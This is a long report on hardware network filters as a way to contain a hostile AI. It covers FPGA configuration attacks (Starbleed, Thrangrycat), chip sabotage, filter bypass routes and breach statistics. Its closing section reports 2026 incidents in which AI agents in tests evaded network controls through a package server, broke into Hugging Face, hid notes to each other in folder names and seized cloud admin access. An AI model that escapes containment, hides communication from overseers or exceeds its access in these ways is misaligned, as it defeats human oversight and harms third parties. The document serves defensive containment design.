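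An attacker can also forge a file that creates short circuits and destroys the chip. Destroying the chip would cut off a hostile AI rather than free it, unless staff hurriedly replaced the filter with something weaker.

Ender and colleagues reported the flaw to Xilinx in September 2019. Xilinx confirmed it the next day and said it couldn't be patched without changing the silicon. The attack didn't work on the newer UltraScale series. For existing boards, the researchers suggest an extra circuit that detects some attacks and erases the key, but they say this only makes the attack harder.

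Starbleed shows a limit to the FPGA's advantage of being repairable, because the owner can replace the filter circuit but not the engine that loads it. Ender and colleagues describe a way to move more of the protection into the replaceable part. The chip first loads a small unencrypted circuit after checking that it is authentic, and this circuit then decrypts the real configuration. If someone breaks the decryption, the owner can update it. The check of the first circuit still has to be built permanently into the chip.

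Starbleed needs access to a configuration interface, such as the debugging port used to test a board. Earlier attacks on the same chips required laboratory equipment beside the device. On some boards, a small processor that loads the FPGA also has a network connection, so a remote attacker who takes over that processor can reach the interface. A cryptographic check is a poor replacement for Macadam's separate management path, because if the AI has no route to the interface, it can't use Starbleed even against a vulnerable chip.

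Ender and colleagues review two other flaws of this kind. In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods found commands on the debugging port of an Actel ProASIC3 chip that revealed its configuration despite the encryption, a flaw that may have been a deliberate backdoor. Researchers at the security company F-Secure later attacked the Zynq UltraScale+, a chip that combines processors with an FPGA. In a mode that relies on encryption alone, the chip doesn't check the part of the start-up file that determines where the processor starts running code, so an attacker could make it run their own. Owners can avoid the flaw by using a mode that checks digital signatures, as Xilinx had already recommended.

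Keeping traffic away from the programming pins isn't enough, because Xilinx chips also have an internal configuration port that the loaded circuit can use. If a designer connects this port to logic that handles messages, a mistake in that logic could give the AI a way to manage the chip that inspecting the cables would not reveal. A filter that never needs to change while running should leave this port unused, and the designer can check the finished circuit for a connection to it.

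Encrypting an FPGA's configuration can hinder inspection. A technician can read a loaded configuration through the debugging port and compare it with the original, but the chip blocks this readout if encryption is used. Companies encrypt configurations largely to protect their designs from competitors. A filter's rules don't have to be secret, so its operator may do better to skip encryption, keep the port physically inaccessible to the AI and inspect the circuit on site.

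### A router that could rewrite its own guard

Thrangrycat is a configuration attack that did not require breaking any encryption. *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, by Kataria, Housley and colleagues, describes the attack on a Cisco router. At start-up, an FPGA supplies the first program that the router's processor runs and checks the next one. If the check fails, the FPGA resets the processor after about 100 seconds.

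The router's own software could update the FPGA's configuration memory, and neither the update tool nor the FPGA checked whether the new file was genuine. An attacker who had taken over the processor could therefore reconfigure the FPGA that was supposed to detect the takeover. Kataria and colleagues changed 15 bytes of the configuration, plus some checksums, so that the FPGA could no longer reset the processor. The same change blocked later updates to the FPGA's memory.

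The researchers did this without working out what the FPGA's logic did. The chip family has tens of thousands of logic cells but only 150 to 550 input and output pins, so they looked for the settings of the pin that triggers the reset. An attacker with access to a filter's configuration might likewise succeed without understanding its parser, so a complicated or secret design offers little protection.

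The attack was also easier because the FPGA sat beside the path it guarded and could only send a stop signal, so disabling one pin was enough. If every message has to pass through the filter chip, disabling a pin stops the traffic. The attacker then has to make the chip forward messages, which is harder than blocking a stop signal. A design in which an FPGA inspects a copy of the traffic and tells another device what to block would have the same weakness as Cisco's.

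The attack requires full administrative control of the router's operating system. Kataria and colleagues found a second flaw that gives this control to a remote attacker who can log in. According to CERT-EU's *Thrangrycat* (2019), a security advisory for EU institutions, the two flaws together may allow the attack from a remote network.

Cisco (2019) lists dozens of affected products, including several firewalls, and attributes the flaw to an improper check in the code that manages FPGA updates. It promised software fixes and warned that an attack could leave a device unusable until someone replaced the hardware.

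How complete such a repair can be is disputed. Kataria and colleagues argue that a proper fix needs new hardware, because the FPGA can't authenticate its own configuration. Tenable's *Thrangrycat* reports that Cisco publicly disputed that the flaw affects its start-up guard, the Trust Anchor. A software fix can close the known route, but if the new check runs on the router's processor, an attacker who takes over that processor another way may be able to remove the check. Kataria and colleagues demonstrated the attack on one router model and consider it feasible on all Trust Anchors that use the same family of FPGAs.

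Thrangrycat is the strongest practical argument for Macadam's rule. The FPGA was useless as a guard because the computer it guarded was wired to the FPGA's configuration memory. The Data Validator and the FPGA card built by Rivitti and colleagues could be open to the same attack by a hostile AI. A filter's configuration memory should have no connection to any computer that the AI might take over, including the one that manages the filter's updates.

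### Sabotage before delivery

A separate management path does not protect against a chip that was altered before it arrived. Ilhan and colleagues surveyed checks made during design and manufacture and, according to Cankaya and colleagues, found that no single check is enough. An attacker could alter transistors, swap chips or supply a hostile circuit block. Chip designers routinely buy ready-made blocks from outside companies, for example to handle a network connection.

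No single check can cover all of this. An attacker can change a transistor's doping, the treatment that determines how it conducts, without altering the wires, so photographs of the wiring may look normal. A test of the chip's behaviour will miss a hidden function that only a rare message triggers, such as the debugging shortcut described earlier. Even a perfect review of the design can't detect that someone later put a different chip into the package.

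If a hostile block is in an FPGA's configuration, the owner can load a clean configuration once someone finds it, but flaws in the silicon remain until someone replaces the chip.

FPGAs are harder to sabotage at the factory because the factory can't know the buyer's circuit. In an ASIC version of the 16-byte filter, a saboteur could find the comparison with 10,000 in the plans and add a hidden exception. In an FPGA, the same patch of silicon might hold that comparison for one buyer and part of a video decoder for another. The design tools may also move the comparison after any change to the circuit. A buyer can make sabotage harder by buying ordinary chips from several distributors and choosing a random layout after they arrive.

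However, the factory knows what the chip's fixed parts are for, including the configuration engine, which every customer's circuit depends on. Whether or not the ProASIC3 flaw was a backdoor, it shows what one could look like, because it exposed the configuration no matter which circuit the customer had loaded.

The pins are another fixed part of the chip. Kataria and colleagues could defeat a circuit they didn't understand because they knew how it connected to the rest of the device, and a saboteur at the chip factory could use similar knowledge. A network filter usually receives messages through one of the chip's high-speed ports and releases them through another. The saboteur could add a hidden connection between the ports, activated by a long secret pattern in the traffic, that would let messages bypass any filter circuit. This wouldn't require knowing what circuit the chip would later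 hold. The attack is hypothetical, and such a connection might be easier to find under a microscope than one altered transistor.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid having to trust a chip by making its output observable. In their gateway, passive optical splitters copy the light in a fibre, so the data centre's owner can recompute the fingerprints that the device sends to the inspectors and compare the results. The same idea works for a simple filter, where a recorder on the output side could check every released message against the rules. A single forbidden message would prove that the filter had failed.

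The recorder would detect the failure only after the message had left. It also has to read frames exactly as the real receiver does, or the AI could exploit a difference in how they read them, like the one between the Cisco switch and the Intel card. The row of filters from different suppliers, suggested earlier, would be more likely to stop the message, because a saboteur would have to reach every supplier.

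### When an AI helps to write the filter

If engineers ask a hostile AI to write the filter's circuit, the AI can add a flaw without access to a factory. Its code is then like a block from an untrusted outside company, and the flaw can look like an ordinary mistake. A reviewer who found the negative-number error described earlier, for example, would probably blame carelessness.

The best protection is to keep the circuit so small that people can write it themselves. One engineer could write the 16-byte filter in a day or two, and another could write it again independently, so they would have little reason to get help from the AI it is meant to contain. They would be more tempted to delegate a full JSON parser to the AI.

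If an AI does write the circuit, a proof like the one for the 16-byte filter can remove much of the need to trust the AI. The definition of a valid message then becomes the obvious target for attack, so people should write that definition without the AI's help.

Starbleed shows the risk of relying on specifications. Ender and colleagues found the flaw by studying Xilinx's public documents and experimenting with chips. They say comparing the chip with its specification wouldn't have exposed the flaw, because the specification already contained it. Someone would have had to write a separate security rule, such as "decrypted data must never reach a readable register", and test the design against it.

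Engineers can check such rules with information flow analysis, which labels data and tracks where it can go. For a filter, one rule might be that no data from the traffic can reach the internal configuration port. Ender and colleagues caution that some of these methods scale badly and that labelling every signal for a proof is laborious and prone to error. Both problems are smaller for a circuit with 82 bits of memory than for a whole FPGA.

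An AI that can read every chip manual might also find the next flaw like Starbleed before the defenders do. The defenders can use AI systems to search too, and engineers can test any reported flaw on a real chip. They should give little weight to a report that no flaw was found, because a hostile system would say the same thing to hide a flaw it could exploit.

The design tools need the same caution as the circuit. If a laboratory lets AI systems maintain its software, they could alter a tool so that it adds a flaw while translating a correct design. Engineers could use an archived version of the tool from before the AI existed, on a computer the AI has never been able to reach. Old tools have bugs too, as Herklotz and Wickerson found, but nobody could have planted them for this AI. Engineers would still need to compare the finished circuit with its source.

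### Attacks that need someone on site

An attacker with physical access to the chip has many more options. Ender and colleagues describe how researchers recovered the keys of Xilinx chips in 2011, and later of Altera chips, by measuring the chips' power use during decryption. Others picked up the same signal from the chips' electromagnetic emissions. In 2017, Tajik and colleagues shone near-infrared light through the back of a Xilinx chip and read the decrypted configuration from the reflections. Another team heated parts of a chip with a laser and located the bits of a stored key from the resulting changes in current.

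Makers have added protection against power measurements to newer chips, but nobody can add it to the old ones. Protection against physical attack in general is far from solved. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists it as an open challenge for chips that might help enforce AI agreements, where the attackers could include states.

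The AI can't physically probe a chip, but it might persuade or pay someone to do so. If several filters share a key, a laboratory could extract it from a filter bought elsewhere, so the helper may not have to enter the data centre. The AI would then need only a way to load a forged configuration. Someone inside the building could more simply run a cable around the filter.

Software can sometimes produce physical effects without a helper. CLKSCREW, the attack on Arm's TrustZone that Macadam cites, exploited the way chips manage their energy use. An AI that could change the filter's clock speed or supply voltage might cause errors in the filter's logic, so those controls belong on the protected side along with the configuration. A separate power supply would also prevent the AI's servers from causing dips in the filter's voltage.

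The table shows the main ways in which each kind of access could make a hardware filter fail.

| Access needed | Known or possible attack | Type of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages alone | Unusual stacks of headers | Evasion | Software update, or a strict allowlist |
| Messages alone, plus errors or interruptions on a cable | Nested frames, including EtherOops | Evasion | Better cables, stricter receivers, no room for an inner frame |
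| Management path | Starbleed | Subversion | New chip; isolating the interface blocks the attack |
| Management path, through compromised software | Thrangrycat | Subversion | Software update for the known route; a full repair may need new hardware |
| Supply chain | Altered transistors, swapped chips | Subversion, or bypass through a hidden connection | New chip |
| Design work | Hostile circuit blocks, AI-written code or altered tools | Subversion built in before delivery, or evasion through a wrong rule | Corrected configuration for an FPGA, new chip for an ASIC |
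| Physical presence | Key theft with power measurements, light or lasers | Subversion, if the attacker can also load a forged configuration | New keys, and newer chips with better protection |
| Physical presence | A cable around the filter | Bypass | Removing the cable and securing the building |

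## The security record of software firewalls and hardware-enforced gateways

Most known attacks on FPGAs and ASICs come from laboratories. Software firewalls have a much larger record of real break-ins, because companies connect so many of them to the internet and criminals make money by getting past them.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps part of this record in its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It gives civilian federal agencies a deadline for repairing each flaw, and issues an emergency directive when a threat calls for faster action. It has issued at least two since September 2025 for Cisco equipment at the edge of federal networks.

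The first of these, Directive 25-03, concerned Cisco firewalls. CISA (2025) links it to two flaws in the firewalls' VPN web server. Many firewalls provide a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection that lets employees reach an internal network from outside. One flaw gave attackers unauthorised access to the server, and the other let them run their own code on it.

Directive 26-03 followed in February 2026 and covered Cisco's SD-WAN systems, which manage the connections between an organisation's sites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*, one flaw let an attacker without a password get administrative access. It scored 10 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. HSToday's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* quotes CISA's acting director as saying the flaws were so easy to exploit that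 agencies had to act at once.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 884 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in 2025 (*State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026). CISA added 245 flaws to its catalogue that year. Edge devices, which include firewalls, VPN gateways and routers, accounted for 191 of the 884, more than any other type of product.

A follow-up, VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026), sorts a slightly smaller set of 181 edge-device flaws by type. Half were in routers, many of them cheap home models. Another 22 were in firewalls, 11 in web application firewalls (which filter requests to websites), and 4 in dedicated VPN gateways. Together, these three groups make up about one in five of the flaws, all in products that an organisation might buy to keep attackers out. Nine of the 22 firewall flaws were in SonicWall products, six in Cisco's and three in Palo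 Alto Networks'.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, including flaws in products from Cisco, Palo Alto, Check Point, Fortinet, Juniper and SonicWall.

### The share of break-ins that start at a firewall

A list of flaws doesn't show how many break-ins they caused, since attackers may use one flaw to break into thousands of devices and another to break into only a few. Annual breach reports count break-ins, but their results differ widely because they count different things.

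According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31 percent of breaches began with flaws in software of all kinds, which overtook stolen passwords for the first time. Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for network equipment, reports from the same data that VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches played a part in 5 percent of breaches, or about 1,100 of the more than 22,000 confirmed, up from 1.5 percent a year earlier. Some of the increase comes from Verizon moving remote access cases from the "server" category to the "network" category.

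*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident investigators at Mandiant, reports a similar overall share. Attackers used a software flaw in 32 percent of the 2025 cases with a known entry point, but the three flaws they used most often were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) attributes 24.6 percent of incidents to flaws and 43.9 percent to valid accounts that lacked a second login step.

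The insurer At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) finds that VPNs were the entry point in 73 percent of ransomware cases with a known entry point in 2025, up from 66 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2023. A third of all its ransomware claims started with SonicWall equipment. At-Bay's figures cover companies with revenues of up to $500 million, which often have few security staff. Entry through a VPN also doesn't prove that the VPN had a flaw, since an attacker with a stolen password can log in as an employee would.

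The share is therefore about 5 percent of all breaches or about 73 percent of one insurer's ransomware cases. Both figures start from successful break-ins and leave out the firewalls that held, so they don't measure the chance that a particular firewall will fail within a year. They also describe attackers who mostly choose the easiest victim. An AI behind a single gateway can't switch to an easier target, so it would have reason to spend far more effort on that gateway than most criminals would.

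### A flaw in Cisco's firewall manager

Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center is a server with a web interface through which administrators control many firewalls at once, along with web filtering and malware detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders US Government to Patch Maximum Severity Cisco Flaw* describes how a ransomware group called Interlock got in through that interface.

The flaw was in how the server handled objects from the programming language Java. A Java program can pack an object in its memory into a string of bytes, which another program can unpack to rebuild the object. During unpacking, the bytes influence which parts of the receiving program run. Cisco's server unpacked bytes from people who hadn't logged in, so an attacker could send a specially built object that made the server run the attacker's code with full control of the machine. A server attacked this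 way behaves much like Dullien's weird machine, with the object as its program.

Amazon's cloud division dated the first attacks using the Cisco flaw to 26 January 2026. Cisco released a patch 37 days later, on 4 March. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 19 March and gave agencies three days to fix it. An agency that installed the patch on the last day had been exposed for 55 days.

Installing the patch wasn't enough for victims Interlock had already compromised, because the group had left two remote-control programs and a memory-only backdoor on their systems. It also installed an ordinary remote desktop product as a reserve, in case someone found the other tools. Such programs can't be installed on a filter that has no processor.

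The attackers in this case took over the server that sets the firewalls' rules, so they did not need any rule to fail. Taking over that server would have helped them just as much if the firewalls had checked packets in fixed logic but still loaded their rules from it.

### Which part of the device fails

Several other recent cases began outside the part of the product that checks traffic. In October 2026, CISA listed a flaw in the management interface of Palo Alto firewalls. Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) explains that an attacker who could log in to the interface could run any code on the firewall. Palo Alto had a signature for the attack but warned that variants might escape it, which is the usual weakness of a blocklist. In May, CISA had listed a different Palo Alto flaw that let attackers bypass a login check, according to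 a notice reproduced in Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity* (2026).

Until customers could install the October repair, Palo Alto advised them to accept management connections only from trusted internal addresses. That advice is sensible against outsiders, but in a data centre with a hostile AI, the AI's computers may have internal addresses, which the advice treats as safe.

VPN functions are another frequent entry point. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes an attack on Ivanti's Connect Secure gateways that combined three flaws. One let the attackers bypass the login and run code, another let them upload files, and the third gave them greater privileges. Ivanti supplies a tool that checks its gateways for tampering, but the attackers evaded it, so a clean result didn't prove that a gateway was safe. Any device that inspects itself with its own processor has this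 problem. Checking an unencrypted FPGA's configuration on a separate computer avoids it.

Attackers also exploited Cisco's Expressway gateways, which carry video calls and messages between a company and the outside. The gateways work in pairs, much like Robbins's catcher and thrower, with one device facing the internet and the other inside the company's network. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks* reports that the devices could also run commands on each other through a shared database service. The service didn't check certificates properly. According to F6, a security company in Moscow, attackers broke into two internet-facing devices and used one of them to reach two more on the internal network. A protocol break made from two computers gives little protection if the computers also trust each other over a second connection.

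A hostile AI would probably be most interested in a flaw in Cisco's Secure Email Gateway, because exploiting it requires only a message. The flaw was in the program that scans attachments for malware. File locations can include a notation that means "one folder up", and a program that follows this notation carelessly may write a file where it shouldn't. An attacker could email a specially made attachment through the gateway, place files anywhere on it, and run commands with full control. The flaw affected gateways that used a particular malware service with an older version of the scanner.

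A state machine with no file system can't make that mistake, but it also can't scan an attachment for malware. A strict hardware filter would drop the attachment, so the operators would have to decide whether they could do without it.

Strict hardware filters avoid many of these flaws by leaving out VPN logins, web pages and file scanning. A software firewall could leave them out too, so some of the difference between the two security records may come from having fewer functions rather than from using circuits instead of programs.

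### How long repairs take

Software makers can repair a flaw quickly. On a Saturday in 2026, security companies phoned organisations and told them to disconnect their Citrix NetScaler gateways, which balance and authenticate connections to company networks. Attackers were using two unpublished flaws, and more than 20,000 gateways were exposed to the internet. TechCentral.ie's *Citrix urges immediate upgrades of NetScaler amid widespread exploitation attempts* reports that Citrix published a security bulletin the next day and urged customers to upgrade.

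Customers are much slower to repair flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes the decline to the growing number of flaws. Its data end in October 2025, before AI models sharply increased the number of flaws being discovered.

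Firewalls are especially awkward to update. Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege* notes that everyone behind a firewall loses their connection while it restarts. Many updates also need checking by hand, and the usual software for managing updates doesn't run on these devices. Some firewalls never get updates because the maker has stopped supporting them. VulnCheck found that 42.5 percent of the edge-device flaws that attackers began using in 2025 affected products whose support had ended or probably had. In February 2026, CISA ordered civilian agencies to remove all unsupported edge devices within 18 months (Jacobs, *CISA is ordering US federal agencies to remove outdated routers and firewalls*).

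An AI laboratory with one gateway and engineers on duty could install a repair within hours, much faster than the 43-day median. But a repair helps only after someone has discovered the flaw. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 23 percent of newly exploited flaws on or before the day of publication. If a hostile AI used an unknown flaw to take over a firewall on a 10-gigabit-per-second link, it could send out a terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes, and a repair the next day would be too late.

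### AI models that look for flaws

AI models have already found large numbers of software flaws. Eclypsium reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 271 in Mozilla's Firefox browser during tests with the company. Microsoft fixed more than 500 flaws in its products in the first five months of 2026, an increase it partly credits to AI.

VulnCheck doubts that this has changed much for attackers. It compiled 1,061 published flaws found with AI and could confirm attacks on only 14 of them (1.3 percent), about the same rate as for other flaws. The 14 include flaws in Windows and in the Linux kernel, which many firewall products use, though VulnCheck doesn't specify whether these flaws were in network code.

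VulnCheck also examined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos to fix their software. Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings. VulnCheck could trace 126 of them to published flaws, and attackers had used one of those flaws. VulnCheck concluded that the danger has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary companies that want to know whether criminals are using AI-found flaws against them, but it is less informative about a hostile AI. Attackers may never use a flaw that defenders find and repair first, so a low number of attacks may partly reflect the defenders' success. Many of Anthropic's findings could still be awaiting repair and publication, and others may turn out to be duplicates or false alarms.

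An AI needs only one usable flaw to get through a particular firewall. The Firefox result suggests that an AI can find plenty of flaws even in software that skilled people have examined for many years. A browser is much larger than a simple packet filter, but a commercial firewall with a VPN, a web interface and malware scanning is also a large program. The 16-byte filter described earlier has only three states and 82 bits of memory for an AI to search.

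### Why the hardware record is hard to read

VulnCheck's list of 181 edge-device flaws includes none in products from Owl, Everfox or Web Sensing, whose filters were described earlier. This is very weak evidence that those filters are secure, because the list covers only flaws that attackers were seen exploiting in 2025, mostly in internet-facing equipment.

There are also far fewer hardware filters to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that there were a million software firewalls and 1,000 hardware filters, and that attackers broke into one in 10,000 of each every year. Software firewalls would suffer about 100 break-ins a year, and hardware filters about one every ten years. The hardware record would look almost perfect even though the two were equally easy to break into.

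Many filters also work in secret networks. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, cross-domain solutions are often custom-made or developed for governments and armed forces, while ordinary network gateways are commercial products. An agency that finds a flaw in a device only it owns has good reasons to tell only the maker.

Outside researchers have less chance to find such flaws. They can buy a used Cisco router, but they may have no legal way to get a filter sold only to governments. Criminals have the same difficulty, which gives the filter some protection. A superhuman AI might partly overcome this difficulty by working from patents, brochures and stolen documents.

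Records of exploited flaws can make a product look safer than it is. VulnCheck thinks attackers seem to take longer to exploit flaws in consumer devices and devices from Chinese makers mostly because detection is poor and makers don't publish their flaws. CISA also normally lists a flaw only if a fix exists, so many discontinued devices are missing from its catalogue. An unfixable flaw in an ASIC could be missing for the same reason, although CISA has sometimes listed unfixable flaws with advice to stop using the product.

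A published flaw in a cross-domain solution may not affect its hardware check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists content filtering software, malware scanners, login systems, logging systems and ordinary firewalls among the common parts of these products, and a flaw in any of them might be reported under the name of the whole product.

In Everfox's appliance, for example, a flaw in the server on the AI's side wouldn't be disastrous, because the verifier is built to handle whatever that server sends. A flaw in the verifier's circuit would be direct evidence against hardware filtering. A flaw in the management interface could be just as dangerous, as Thrangrycat was for Cisco's start-up guard, but it wouldn't show that the checking logic was wrong.

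Certificates have the same limitation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the government's programme for evaluating high-assurance equipment is unlikely to assess a complete cross-domain solution, though it encourages buyers to use high-assurance parts such as data diodes. A buyer may therefore have strong assurance that signals travel only one way, but much less assurance that the filter reads messages correctly.

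The filter maker Owl Cyber Defense claims on its website, in *Minimizing Risk with FPGAs and Hardware-Based Security*, that a properly designed FPGA filter ensures that even a vulnerable processor behind it "will never receive malicious content". The company also complains that one vulnerable processor often guards another, and the field record of software firewalls bears this out. But that record isn't evidence for the company's claim about FPGAs, which would have to be tested on hardware filters under sustained attack.

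### The case for software

The best argument for software is that defenders can inspect and change it easily. Anyone can read an open-source firewall's code, run a copy on a laptop and send it millions of test messages. If someone finds a mistake, the maker can sometimes replace only the faulty part. Cisco fixed the attachment flaw in its email gateway by updating the scanner, so customers on supported versions didn't have to upgrade the whole system.

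An FPGA's source code can be as open as a software firewall's, but fewer people can review it, and turning it into a circuit usually requires the chip maker's closed tools. Engineers can build a program with two independent compilers and compare how the results behave. That is harder for an FPGA if only one company's tools support the chip.

Software can also be small and proved correct. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use. The best-known verified kernel, seL4, has a machine-checked proof that its code follows its specification. A firewall built on such a kernel could run the program that reads hostile messages in one compartment and keep the filtering rules in another. If the AI took over that program, the kernel would stop it from changing the rules.

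The proof wouldn't show that the reading program is correct, and it would depend on assumptions about the processor. Flaws such as Spectre show that those assumptions can be wrong. The lamp controller by Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues avoids part of this problem because its proof includes the processor's design, but almost none of the products in the breach statistics resemble it.

Software is also better suited to complicated rules because it can rebuild split messages, follow thousands of conversations and examine documents. If operators force such work into a circuit that can't do it properly, the filter may become easier to evade, as Sassaman and colleagues showed with their database example.

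Hardware filters are also expensive to run. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the operating costs of a cross-domain solution are likely to be well above those of other systems of similar size. Buyers tend to forget to budget for a secure supply chain, secure transport and disposal, staff with security clearances, and administrators with specialist skills. A small business usually couldn't justify these costs, but a laboratory with one gateway and a model that states want to steal could do so more easily.

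The table compares typical commercial software firewalls with strict hardware filters that have no processor in the checking path. A verified software firewall would do better in several rows than the first column shows, and a hardware filter with a networked management interface would do worse than the other two columns show.

| | Software firewall | FPGA filter | ASIC filter |
|---|---|---|---|
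| State the sender can write | Usually a lot, including connection records and data that control later steps | A few bytes in the simplest designs, many megabits if it tracks connections | The same as an FPGA filter with the same design |
| Effect of a bug | May let the sender run code, change rules and falsify logs | Usually lets some forbidden messages through or blocks valid ones | The same, but the bug stays until someone replaces the chip |
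| Speed of repair | Sometimes a day for the maker, often weeks for customers | A new configuration, plus a visit to the device if the management path is offline | Months or more for a new chip |
| Richness of rules | High: documents, long conversations, changing threats | Low to moderate: fixed formats, ranges and rate limits work best | Low to moderate, and hard to change unless the chip loads its rules separately |
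| Cost | Low to moderate purchase price, with constant updates | Affordable chips, but expensive design, testing and specialist staff | Very high initial cost, which makes sense only for large numbers |
| Supply-chain exposure | Processor, operating system, outside code and every update | Chip, design tools, bought circuit blocks and configuration files | Chip factory, design tools and bought circuit blocks; a saboteur can see the filter's purpose in the plans |
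| Strength of evidence | Large field record with many failures; strong proofs for a few small systems | Speed tests and attacks on chips; small circuits are practical to prove, but field data are poor | Attacks on switch chips; a proof can cover the design but not changes made in the factory |

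## Incidents in which AI systems crossed network boundaries

In 2026, AI systems under test reached external computers several times without their operators' permission. These incidents show how real boundaries fail, and in each case one can work out whether fixed logic would have made a difference. Because the boundaries consisted of software and settings, the incidents are not evidence of how well a hardware filter would hold up.

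Headlines called most of these cases escapes. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) separates OpenAI's case, in which agents exploited their containment, from Anthropic's, in which the test environment had the wrong settings. A hardware filter could have mattered a lot in the first case but not much in the second.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a command line. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. Agents sometimes needed software packages, so OpenAI ran a package server that took their requests, fetched packages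 from the internet and stored copies.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. On 9 July, its network controls blocked an agent from connecting to the internet directly. The agent then exploited the package server to make connections on its behalf. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for the test's answers broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its data sets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

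The agents bypassed the network controls, which worked on the direct route but didn't cover the route through the package server. On 13 July they also ran their own code on the server and obtained a key that let them act as its administrator. Other agents had already controlled an earlier installation of the server from 26 June until OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. OpenAI started a rebuilt server early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later.

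A hardware filter between the package server and the internet would probably have stopped the intrusion. Suppose OpenAI had approved 50,000 packages and numbered them. The filter would pass only short messages containing one of those numbers, and a computer on the far side would fetch the package. Agents in full control of the server could then request any package on the list, but they couldn't log in to Hugging Face or send it a file. They could still send about 16 bits per request through their choice of package, but only to someone who could see which packages they chose.

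A rate limit alone would have done much less, because commands are short and the computers the agents controlled outside OpenAI did most of the work. A program on Hugging Face's machines fetched new commands every five seconds. Even if the filter passed only one of the 16-byte messages described earlier per second, a 1,000-byte program would get out in about nine minutes, provided a computer outside was ready to decode it.

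The filter also wouldn't have depended on anyone recognising the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to the agents' misuse of the package server but advised that the test could continue.

### What a filter at the edge would have missed

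Agents in separate sandboxes used the package server to leave each other notes. An investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used this unapproved channel between 7 and 13 July (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports that nearly 700 agents coordinated against Hugging Face.

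The notes never left OpenAI's network, so they wouldn't have passed through a filter on the internet connection. The agents didn't need a flaw to write them. In May they used the server password that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages. After OpenAI restricted the types of request in July, agents put their messages in folder names. This is evasion, because the server accepted a legal request with a message in its free field. OpenAI could have stopped this by putting a filter in front of each sandbox and allowing only package numbers there too.

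In a separate case on 26 May, agents with permission to use the web reached Hugging Face through a web cache that OpenAI provided for browsing. They used passwords that other people had accidentally published and set up a relay to other websites. A hardware filter with the same rules as the cache would have let this traffic through, because a login with a stolen password has the same form as any other login.

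On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and created new connections to the internet there. In a rented cloud, the network boundary is a setting that anyone who takes over the right account can change. A hardware filter has to be on a cable that carries all the traffic, so to use one, OpenAI would have had to run the test on machines whose cables it controlled. Moving the test to such machines might have helped as much as the filter.

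### Access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of those six runs affected the same organisation, and the other two affected one organisation each.

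The models were supposed to break into fictional companies on a closed network run by Irregular, a company that builds such tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. One model attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional one. Another published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

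The route to the internet was open, so no filter failed here. A hardware filter would have blocked that route, but people who believe a network is closed have no reason to buy one. An advantage of physical separation is that an inspector can follow a cable and see where it ends. A cheaper precaution would be to have a harmless program try to reach the internet before each test and cancel the test if the program succeeds.

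By September, OpenAI had replaced live internet access in the training of its most advanced models with a stored copy of part of the web. On 20 September, a model got past this restriction. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI attributes this to a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numeric addresses. OpenAI paused training of these models until 1 October.

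The cause was again a rule that allowed traffic it should have blocked. An FPGA programmed with the same mistake would have let the model out too. But a model that uses only stored web pages doesn't need to look up outside addresses, so a strict filter would have no rule allowing DNS. A software firewall can also leave out DNS, though someone in a hurry could switch it back on more easily than in hardware.

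### Access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a hacking exercise, which it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

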